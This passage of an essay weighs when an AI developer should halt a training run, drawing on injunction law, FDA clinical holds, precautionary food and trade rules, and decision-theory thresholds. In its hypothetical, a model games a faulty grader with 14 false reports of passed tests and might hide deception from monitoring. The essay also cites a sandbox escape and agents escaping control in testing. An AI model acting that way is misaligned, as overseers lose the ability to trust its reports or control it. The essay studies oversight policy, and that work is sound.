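| Preliminary injunction | Likely success in the case, likely irreparable harm without the order, a balance of hardship in the applicant's favour, and a benefit to the public interest | Both sides | Usually until the case ends |
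| Permanent injunction | Actual success in the case, irreparable injury that money cannot repair, a favourable balance of hardship, and no damage to the public interest | Both sides, normally after a trial | No fixed limit, though the court can change or lift it |

Even the early steps require more than weak evidence. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), conservation groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because it might harm whales. Lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court said such harm must be likely. In another case, two people asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction to stop a man from using their likenesses to promote an investment fund. That court also looked for likely success in the case and likely irreparable injury.

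The steps differ mainly in how thoroughly the court has examined the evidence. A judge may begin with one side's sworn statement, then read both sides' arguments, and finally hold a trial. An AI developer could do the same, acting first on a reviewer's transcripts, then also on her colleague's reply, and finally on completed tests.

Judges are reluctant to act after hearing only one side. In July 2026 a federal court refused to issue a restraining order because it was "not persuaded" that it had to act before hearing the defendants, according to a motion published by the ACLU (2026). The court then treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction. WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026) reports that in October a judge in Highlands County, Florida, also refused to ban political advertisements without a hearing. He told the Republican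 Party of Florida to serve the defendants with the papers and arrange one.

Federal courts also usually make a private applicant put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. An employee who stops a training run could hardly put up enough to cover the loss. Her company has to bear the cost of a mistaken stop, and a short time limit keeps that cost down.

### Drug trials and food safety

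The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the agency its plans and wait 30 days, and may then start unless the FDA objects. The agency can impose a hold during those 30 days or later. It can hold an early trial because volunteers face an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, or because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk.

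Before putting a trial on hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless the danger is immediate and serious. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial can't resume until the FDA allows it.

These deadlines apply to the FDA's replies, but the hold never expires. The FDA can impose a hold because evidence is missing, as the fourth view would allow, but it doesn't need stronger evidence to keep the hold in force for a year. The drug company ends the hold by supplying the missing evidence or changing the trial.

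Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law similarly lets authorities provisionally restrict a food when they have assessed the available information and found a possible harm to health, but the science is still uncertain. The restriction must be proportionate, and the authorities must review it within a reasonable period, which depends on the type of risk and the research needed.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a comparable rule in Article 5.7 of its SPS Agreement, which covers trade restrictions meant to protect people, animals and plants. A government may act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan had required a pest treatment to be tested separately on each variety of certain fruits, in case it worked less well on some. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against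 Japan, finding that it had not reviewed this requirement in time, partly because the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect.

The FDA leaves the drug company to find the missing information, while the WTO rule leaves it to the government that imposed the restriction. At an AI developer, a reviewer who stops a run rarely has the computers or staff to test her fear properly. The FDA's arrangement would suit her better, because the people who want to continue the run have the means to investigate.

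### What the suits against AI developers would have to show

Several plaintiffs have sued in American state courts to restrict AI development. These courts follow steps broadly similar to those of federal courts, though their tests differ somewhat.

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He is asking for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction, which would take effect before trial.

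An applicant for a court-ordered halt in Florida normally has to show that they will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely, that no other remedy is adequate, and that the order would benefit the public. Uthmeier argues that under the state's consumer protection law he needs only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can establish by showing that he will probably win, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. If the judge agrees, Florida could get a long, broad halt by meeting an easier test than a private applicant would face for a short one.

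Much of the Florida attorney general's evidence comes from OpenAI. He cites its security incidents and Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can control them. In Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, he calls his request a rare one that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed". But in calling for industry-wide rules, Altman did not admit that OpenAI is breaking consumer law, which is what Florida has to show. It is also unclear how a model still in training deceives consumers. Tom's Hardware doubts that an order under this law would have force outside Florida.

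OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed, which made an urgent order look less necessary, but the company resumed training three days later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending on 13 November, six weeks after training resumed. A motion of this kind therefore cannot replace a halt that must begin within hours. To get a permanent injunction, Florida would have to prove its case.

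Eight other states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. This would put the burden of proof on the company, and nobody yet knows how to meet that standard.

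Neither Geo News nor Claims Journal mentions a request by the eight states for an order before trial. Without such an order, the states have to win the case before a court can stop anything. If they ask for one, the court will want to know what harm it would prevent. In its complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Idaho claims that the public "has suffered irreparable harm", including deaths, cyberattacks and a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Past deaths and attacks would matter mainly as evidence that similar harm could happen again. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. As of mid-October, no court had found any of the allegations to be true.

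Four nonprofits made the broadest request on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a freeze on developing and deploying new advanced models and a ban on models training themselves, Hayes reports in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show first that the defendants' conduct cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they have had to divert staff and money from other projects, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

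To get a restraining order in California without notifying the companies, the nonprofits would have to show that great or irreparable injury would occur before a hearing could be held. The judge would then have to hold that hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. For a preliminary injunction, California judges weigh the plaintiffs' chance of success and the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This may help plaintiffs who fear an enormous harm. For a permanent injunction, the nonprofits would have to prove that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair and likely to continue.

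The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". That estimate is poor evidence of what an order issued this month would prevent. Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares may help the plaintiffs more. Courts issue injunctions when money cannot repair the damage, and Anthropic comes close to conceding this in the filing when it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The case is at an early stage, and the companies had not yet presented their arguments when Hayes wrote.

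California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concentrates on tests of dangerous models in insecure environments. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that no court has tested the allegations and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. If California seeks a preliminary injunction and shows that it will probably win, judges will presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to OpenAI, though the company can rebut this. Because the alleged incidents happened during tests, they would support an order to make testing safer much better than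 an order to stop all development.

### OpenAI's half hour

A company can act much faster than a court. OpenAI announced an alert procedure in August 2026. Under it, the company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert about that activity within 30 minutes.

The burden of proof therefore shifts after half an hour. Until then the work may continue despite the doubt, but afterwards the doubt is a reason to stop it. If the team then thinks the alert is 90% likely to be false, the evidence is still not conclusive, and the 10% chance of a real violation is enough for a pause.

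The half hour gives staff time to dismiss a false alarm without interrupting the work, but a real violation continues in the meantime. OpenAI also aims to issue its alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. In the September sandbox escape, the run continued for about two and a half hours. If that alert had the highest priority, staff exceeded their limit by about two hours.

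OpenAI's announcement does not specify how long the pause may last or what evidence is needed to end it. If staff must prove that the alert was false before restarting, one unresolved alert could stop a run for weeks, but if a manager can restart the run at will, the pause may give little protection. Forlini says the new procedures call for an immediate pause, while OpenAI's phrase, "are expected to pause", seems to leave some discretion.

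The procedure also starts only when the monitoring system raises an alert. An employee who notices something the system missed cannot start the 30-minute clock, although OpenAI could easily give her that power.

### The run with 14 false reports

The invented reviewer could use such a power. A developer might adopt the following ladder for her case.

| Length of halt | Evidence needed | Who decides |
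|---|---|---|
| One hour | Good-faith belief, with particular transcripts to point to | The reviewer alone |
| Three days | Reasonable belief after a first check, and a test that could prove it wrong | A safety lead from outside the project |
| Two weeks | Objective evidence that the simplest harmless explanation is not enough | Senior managers, after hearing both sides |
| Indefinite | Strong evidence that further training is dangerous and that no available safeguard is adequate | The chief executive and board, with written conditions for a restart |

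She stops the run for an hour, and her colleague gives the grader an invented report of passed tests. The grader awards it full marks, so he was right about the fault. If the fault explained all 14 false reports, staff could repair the grader and resume from a copy saved before the trouble began. But if two of the reports came from tasks with a different grader that works properly, the fault would not explain those two. The first check would not have ruled out what she fears, and a planned test would then justify a three-day stop.

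Engineers use the three days to train a separate copy with the repaired grader. The main run made about 9,500 attempts a day, so a copy working at the same speed would make about 28,600. At the old rate of 14 in 200,000, it would produce about two false reports. If the repair had changed nothing, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing no false reports. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, the engineers would need about 43,000 attempts without one, which would take four and a half days. They could get an answer sooner by focusing on the kinds of task where the false reports appeared.

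Suppose instead that the copy produces six false reports, all on tasks with sound graders. Anyone can check these reports, and the original fault cannot explain them. This would justify a two-week stop, during which the company could test the model on unrelated work and try to train the behaviour out. If that succeeded, the run could resume with closer checks. An indefinite halt would need much stronger evidence, such as a retrained model that still misreports its work and hides this from the monitoring the company relies on.

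The amount of work stopped would also depend on the evidence. If the same faulty grader scored tasks in four other runs, the first hour's check would justify suspending those tasks as well, but not stopping all of the company's research.

### When the time runs out

A time limit needs a rule for what happens if it expires before the question is settled. If work resumes automatically, anyone who wants it to resume only has to wait. A project manager could leave the reviewer's tests at the back of the queue until the three days had passed. The FDA avoids this problem because its 30-day clock for lifting a hold starts only when the drug company has sent a complete answer.

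A developer could require a named person to decide what happens when a halt expires, and keep the work stopped until that person signs. Days when the project withheld staff or computers would not count towards the halt's time limit. An undecided case could pass to a more senior person after 24 hours, so that the sign-off does not become a new source of delay.

Temporary halts can also last too long. In 2003 the EU made its ban on five growth hormones for cattle provisional while it sought more complete scientific information, and the ban was still in force 20 years later. American courts guard against this by requiring a restraining order that outlasts its limit to meet the test for a preliminary injunction, a rule from *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). By the same principle, four consecutive three-day halts over one worry would total 12 days and need as much evidence as a two-week halt. Anyone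 who wanted to renew a halt would have to present a new result or explain why a test had not finished.

Slow hazards fit this system less well. The uranium dust at TNS threatened workers' health over years, and a model's tendency to deceive might show only after months of further training or use. A reviewer with three days could fail every time to confirm such a hazard, and colleagues might take each failure as a reason to ignore her next warning.

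The EU's food law offers a partial remedy by tying the date of review to the research needed. A developer could likewise make a halt last as long as a decisive test takes, so the invented run would stop for four and a half days instead of three. If the test would take months, the company could narrow the halt, for example by keeping the model away from outside tools and postponing its release while small-scale training continued. It could also record unconfirmed warnings and reopen the question when different people reported the same behaviour.

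These remedies all depend on staff being able to study the hazard while the main run is stopped. If the hazard appears only in a larger or more fully trained model, staff will learn little from a pause, and the developer will eventually have to decide whether to continue based on the evidence it already has.

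## The costs of false halts and missed halts

A developer that has learned all it can from a pause still has to decide whether its evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough, and Rudner thought this decision had to depend on the seriousness of a mistake. For example, he thought people should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

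Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the idea to animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If a test exaggerates the danger, regulators set limits that are too strict and industry bears the cost. If it understates the danger, public health suffers. For any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A better test can reduce both, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

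Douglas points out that scientists make risky choices long before they report a result. This complicates the sensible idea that scientists should only estimate probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences, so that a reviewer at an AI developer would report a 3% chance of danger and an executive would decide what to do about it. When seven pathologists re-examined slides of rat livers from an important dioxin study, for example, they could not agree on which growths were cancerous and settled it by majority vote. The invented reviewer made a similar choice when she decided which transcripts counted as false reports. Had she included careless summaries, she might have found 40 instead of 14.

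### The threshold probability

Let F be the cost of a halt, and L the loss if the hazard is real and work continues, including losses to people outside the company. Let e be the share of that loss the halt would avert, and p the probability that the hazard is real.

If work goes on, the expected loss is p × L. If the developer halts, it pays F for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the halt does not avert, which is p × (1 − e) × L. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when

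F + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to p × e × L > F. The threshold probability is F / (e × L).

Using invented figures, suppose that stopping the reviewer's run for two weeks would cost $200 million. Suppose also that if the model is learning to deceive people, the eventual loss would be $100 billion, and the halt would avert a tenth of that, or $10 billion. The threshold is then $200 million divided by $10 billion, or 2%, and the halt is worth its cost if the probability of the hazard is higher than that.

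At that threshold, one halt in 50 would be for a real hazard and the other 49 would be false. The 50 halts would cost $10 billion in total and the correct one would avert a $10 billion loss, so the developer would break even. A manager who looked only at how often halts were correct would think the policy was failing badly.

The threshold depends heavily on L, the size of the loss. If the loss were $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and if it were $10 billion, it would rise to 20%. If it were only $1 billion, the halt would avert at most $100 million, so it would not be worth its $200 million cost even if the hazard were certain to occur. The Hugging Face break-in probably did well under $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's two-week pause makes more sense as protection against something worse that the same weaknesses might have allowed.

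Two people can agree completely about the transcripts and still want different evidence standards because they have different losses in mind. They should state those losses before they argue about the evidence. The formula also assumes that someone can assign a number to p, which is not always possible.

### How the length of a halt changes the answer

At the same daily cost, a one-day halt would cost about $14 million and a six-month halt $2.6 billion. If each averted a tenth of the loss, the thresholds would be about 0.14% and 26%. But a longer halt will usually avert more, because staff have more time to find and repair the fault. The last two columns of the table below use invented figures for the share of the loss averted.

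| Length | Cost | Threshold if every halt averts 10% | Share averted if longer halts avert more | Threshold in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $14 million | 0.14% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Two weeks | $200 million | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Six months | $2.6 billion | 26% | 50% | 5.2% |

The evidence thresholds for short and long halts are much closer together when longer halts avert more harm. So whether a long halt should require far stronger evidence depends partly on how quickly its benefits level off. Halting for another five months after a two-week repair may add cost without any benefit, but a two-week halt may waste money if the developer needs six months to build a safeguard.

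A developer choosing how long to halt should compare the extra cost of a longer halt with the extra loss it would avert. In the last column's example, going from two weeks to six months costs another $2.4 billion and averts another $40 billion if the hazard is real. Six months is therefore better than two weeks only if the probability of the hazard is above 6%, although it is better than no halt at any probability above 5.2%.

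Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the hazard is real, and her colleague thinks there is a 1% chance. Both should support a one-day halt if it would avert a tenth of the loss, but the colleague should oppose it if it would avert only a hundredth. They might settle their dispute sooner by working out how much of the loss a day's halt would avert than by arguing about deception.

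A short halt can also be worthwhile for what staff learn from it. Suppose a one-day test would show for certain whether the hazard is real, and the developer would then stop for six months only if it was. With the table's figures, stopping for a real hazard would cost $2.6 billion and avert $50 billion, a net saving of $47.4 billion. The one-day halt would be worth its $14 million cost if the chance of a hazard were above 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. Most of that benefit comes from the test. If engineers can run it while training continues, the halt itself adds only protection against what might go wrong that day.

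### What is known about the cost of a halt

No developer has published the cost of a halt in dollars, so $200 million is a guess, though not an absurd one.

Part of the cost is idle computing. If a run occupies 100,000 chips that would each rent for $3 an hour, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $100 million. This estimate is probably too high, because a developer can usually use some of the chips for other work.

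Delayed sales are another part of the cost. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which repeats a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of November. If a new model would raise that by 5%, OpenAI would forgo about $96 million in revenue by releasing it two weeks late. But revenue is not profit, and some customers would buy later.

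OpenAI's revenue was also nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter. Freedom Bunker estimates the gap at about $12 billion a year, or $460 million every two weeks. The Journal's sources blamed a cool reception for GPT-6.2 rather than the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that releasing a disappointing model can also be expensive.

A halt can delay a release by less than it delays the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) warned in August that the pause could delay GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had not announced a release date, and the model still came out in September. Even so, OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety cases and reviews between stages "slow the pace of model releases".

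Developers seem to worry most about losing ground to rivals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei's remark that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. Amodei has an interest in making his company's caution look like a large sacrifice, and outsiders cannot check the claim. They also cannot check the six-week delay, because they never saw the original schedule.

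A lead may also be easier to regain than developers fear. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. The figures come from one data provider, but they suggest that many customers switch within weeks. A developer that falls behind could win customers back with its next good model, unless being ahead helps its rival build new models faster.

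It is unclear whether investors saw Anthropic's delay as a loss. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

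A halt may also harm the public by delaying the technology's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If AI eventually saved a million lives a year, a two-week delay would mean about 38,000 more deaths. On this assumption, delayed benefits would be by far the greatest harm from a halt. But a two-week halt at one company would rarely delay medicine by two weeks, because its rivals would still be working and drug trials would still take years.

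In an interview quoted in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei guessed that caution might mean 9% economic growth instead of 10%. His guess was about caution across the whole economy, so it can't be used to estimate the economic cost of a particular halt.

Staff may also learn from false halts to ignore alarms. No AI developer has published a measurement of this effect, but even a small one could be costly. If each false halt made staff one percentage point more likely to ignore the next real hazard, and acting on that hazard would avert $10 billion in losses, each false halt would cost an extra $100 million. That would raise the two-week threshold from 2% to about 3%.

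How a false halt affects staff's response to later alarms probably depends on how managers treat it. If staff see that a halt led to a useful fix, they may take the next alarm more seriously, even if the original fear was wrong.

### If rivals carry on

A halt is worth only the part of the loss that it averts. The hypothetical loss of $100 billion is 500 times the cost of the halt, but a halt at one developer may avert very little of that loss if its rivals carry on.

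Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. AI might be safer if all developers slowed down, but one that slows alone could lose customers and technical ground without making the world much safer. An AI laboratory likewise concluded, in a report summarised by Fudan University, that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one.

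If competition cuts the share of the loss that the two-week halt averts from 10% to 1%, the probability of danger needed to justify the halt rises from 2% to 20%. If the share is below 0.2%, the halt is not justified even when the danger is certain.

A halt could also make things worse by letting a less careful rival take the lead. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts see this as a reason no company can credibly slow down alone. Suppose a two-week halt has a 1% chance of giving the lead to a rival whose carelessness would add $20 billion to the expected loss. That adds $200 million to the cost of halting and doubles the threshold to 4%.

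The argument that a halt is pointless because rivals will carry on is sound for some hazards and very weak for others. It applies to the fear that AI in general is becoming too capable, since rivals will soon create the same danger and one company's halt may achieve little. But if a particular run might break into somebody's servers, stopping it prevents that break-in, whatever rivals do. Most of the halts disclosed in 2026 were over what a developer's own models had done or might do, so competition gave those developers little excuse to keep going.

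Stopping the run would prevent only some of the harm the reviewer fears. It would keep this model from deceiving its users, but another company could still train a deceptive model with its own faulty grader. A published warning might prevent that.

Competition also reduces the harm a false halt does to the public. If rivals would produce much the same medicines and software anyway, people lose little when one developer stops for two weeks. A company cannot consistently argue that its halt would be useless because others will build the same thing, and also that the halt would deprive the public of its products.

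The fear of a less careful rival also gives developers a convenient reason not to stop. If several developers each believe they are the careful one and act on that belief, none will stop. A developer that relies on this argument should say which rival it means, how large its own lead is, and what the rival does less carefully. WPXI reports Amodei's view that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A two-week halt would use up between 4% and 8% of such a lead, and a six-month halt between half and all of it. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against long halts than against short ones.

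### Narrow halts and joint halts

A developer can often lower the threshold by halting less of the work. Suppose the reviewer's company suspends only the tasks scored by the suspect grader, at a cost of $10 million over two weeks. If this averts 5% of the loss, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, because the narrower halt costs a twentieth as much as the full halt and averts half as much of the loss.

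OpenAI's summer halts were narrow in this way, and OpenAI reports that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. With a narrow halt, staff may stop the wrong thing. If the reviewer's colleague is mistaken and the false reports are unrelated to the grader, suspending its tasks prevents almost no harm.

Joint halts lower the threshold by averting a larger share of the loss. Suppose one developer acting alone would avert 1% of the loss, and three acting together would avert 15%. The joint halt would cost $600 million and avert $15 billion if the hazard is real, so its threshold would be 4%, compared with 20% for the lone halt. None of the three would fall behind the others by halting. The staff who signed the summer's open letter wanted roughly this kind of halt, and Nolan reports that developers would like a neutral, government-backed body to check that everyone had slowed down.

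A joint halt can also cost far more than the combined cost of separate halts at the same companies. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A two-week halt at one company would barely affect those expectations, but a long halt across the industry might.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, thinks even a joint American halt would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei replies in effect that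 stopping is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much of the loss a pause would avert. Lifland thinks a pause could lead other countries to pause too, and that it might then avert a large share of the loss, while Amodei expects them to continue their AI work. Nobody has tested either prediction, and a two-week halt at one company would not test them.

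Amodei believes that one company can influence its competitors. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. A lone halt could be more valuable if rivals copied it too. But thezvi objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". The summer pauses of 2026 do not show whether one company's halt leads another to halt, because Anthropic disclosed its pause soon after OpenAI did but had security incidents of its own to respond to.

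### Who pays for each mistake

A developer bears most of the losses from a false halt, but most of the harm from a missed halt would fall on strangers. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore require more evidence before halting than society would want. The figures below are again invented and apply to a two-week halt.

| | Developer's own interests | Society as a whole |
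|---|---|---|
| Idle computing and delayed sales | $200 million | $200 million |
| Customers lost to rivals | $300 million | Nothing, since rivals gain them |
| Benefits that reach the public late | Nothing | $300 million |
| Total cost of the halt | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss if the hazard is real and work goes on | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Share averted | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold probability | 50% | 5% |

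The halt costs the same in both columns, but the developer would need a probability of harm ten times as high before stopping. This is entirely because the developer is assumed to bear only a tenth of the loss, since many victims could never trace the harm to the company or win compensation.

Society's threshold can also be higher than the developer's. If a two-week halt delayed $6 billion of benefits to the public, for example, society's threshold would rise to 62%. A company that attracts customers and employees by looking careful might then stop more readily than patients waiting for a treatment would want.

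The developer usually both chooses the threshold and interprets the evidence. The dioxin case gives some reason to worry about that. In 1990 the paper industry, which stood to lose from strict limits, paid for the new reading of the rat liver slides. Douglas reports that this reading led the state of Maine to relax its regulation. The pathologists may have been honest, and scientists had changed how they classified liver growths since the first reading. But regulators had no such reading paid for by people exposed to dioxins.

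A regulator could reduce this difference by setting the threshold itself or by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause. If the developer in the table had to pay the full $100 billion, it would choose a threshold of 5% instead of 50%.

The reviewer also faces personal consequences, which differ from those in either column. If she stops the run and the hazard is not real, her colleagues will remember the lost fortnight. If the hazard is real and the halt prevents it, she may never be able to show that she was right. An employee who expects to lose a promotion over a false halt will wait until she thinks the chance of a real hazard is far above 2%, or even 50%. If a company wants her to halt runs when that chance is 2%, it should expect about 49 of every 50 halts to be false, and it has to make sure she isn't penalized for them.

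## Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

The threshold formula treats halting as a single choice between stopping and continuing, based on current evidence. A developer can often wait and learn more before choosing. Waiting is most valuable when one of the choices is irreversible.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that permanently destroys a natural area. A planner who keeps a forest this year can still clear it later, but clearing it can't be undone. If the planner expects to learn what the forest is worth, clearing it now has a further disadvantage, because the knowledge will come too late to use. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value."

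Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, similarly argued that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. His case was a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. An example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. Once the facts are known, keeping a forest may turn out to be worth 320 or 60, while clearing it at that point is worth 140. A planner who has waited can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

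### What waiting is worth

In an invented example, continuing a training run is worth 10 if it is safe and −190 if the hazard is real, and there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real. Stopping for good is worth 0. The developer can also pause for a test that always gives the right answer, then continue only if the run is safe. Pausing reduces the value of either outcome by 3.

| Choice | If the run is safe | If the hazard is real | Expected value |
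|---|---|---|---|
| Go on now | 10 | −190 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the test | 7 | −3 | 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6 |

Without the test, the developer's best choice is to stop for good. Testing preserves a 90% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 9 before subtracting any losses from the pause. The value of information is the improvement in the expected result from having the test. Here it is 9, so the developer should give up at most 9 to run the test.

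Waiting is better here because the harm is permanent. If the developer could repair most of the damage, so that a real hazard caused a loss of only 20, continuing immediately would be worth 7 and waiting would still be worth 6.

Real tests miss some hazards. If the test raises no false alarms, the expected value of waiting is 6 minus 19 times the share of real hazards it misses. Waiting is then better than stopping for good only if the test catches more than about 68% of real hazards.

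A test that catches only half of real hazards would be useless. Going on is worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard is below 5%, and a clean result from this test would lower it from 10% to about 5.3%. The developer would have to stop whatever the result, and would have lost 3 by pausing for the test. A test that catches 60% could change the decision, but it would improve the outcome by only 1.4 on average, less than the 3 lost by pausing. False alarms do much less harm than missed hazards in this example. A test that caught every real hazard would still be worth waiting for if it wrongly flagged half of all safe runs.

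A pause is worthwhile only if something done during it could change the decision. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, makes the same point more formally for all-or-nothing choices, where option value can never exceed the value of information. Staff who want to pause a run should be able to name the test they will do and the result that would make them stop.

People who want a pause could also name an improvement to be made during it. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay can also help if the action will be better later. If engineers spent the pause building a safeguard that cut the possible loss from 190 to 20, waiting would be worth 4 even if they learned nothing about the hazard. This reasoning could justify Anthropic's six-week delay to improve its safeguards.

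A good test also makes the exact probability less important. With the perfect test, waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of a hazard is between about 1.6% and 70%, so two colleagues who estimate it at 3% and 60% should both want the same pause.

### What waiting can lose

Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). They did not think it was enough to forbid an action.

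Fisher and Hanemann's argument also assumes that the planner can learn without developing the land. They accept that if people can learn only by developing it, the case for some development becomes stronger. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to sell. They argue that uncertainty about environmental damage is different because scientists can usually reduce it through research that doesn't require development.

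Engineers can study some AI hazards without further training, for example by inspecting a grader while a run is paused. Other hazards may be impossible to study without more training. In those cases it matters how much training is needed, and engineers may be able to learn about the hazard by training a small copy of the model first.

Stopping can also be hard to undo. Kapur (2022) notes that an organisation with limited capacity may never return to a postponed project, even if it later proves to be a good one, or may return to it only by delaying newer projects. A paused training run could similarly lose its computers to the next model. If a halt delays a cure, the deaths of patients in the meantime are as irreversible as any deaths caused by a dangerous model.

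The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but warming continues while they wait. When one choice could have irreversible effects, that is therefore a reason to check whether the alternative could too. The risk of irreversible harm from AI work favours a pause most clearly when the pause is short, because a few days will seldom destroy a project or a company's lead.

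The size of the effect is uncertain too. The OECD reports that when Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated option value for forests in Costa Rica, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Economists have also disputed whether the effect holds when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. An AI developer that can slow a run or suspend part of it also has more than an all-or-nothing choice.

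### Choosing by the worst outcome

All of these calculations need at least a rough probability, but sometimes nobody can defend any number. Decision theorists call this uncertainty and reserve the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known.

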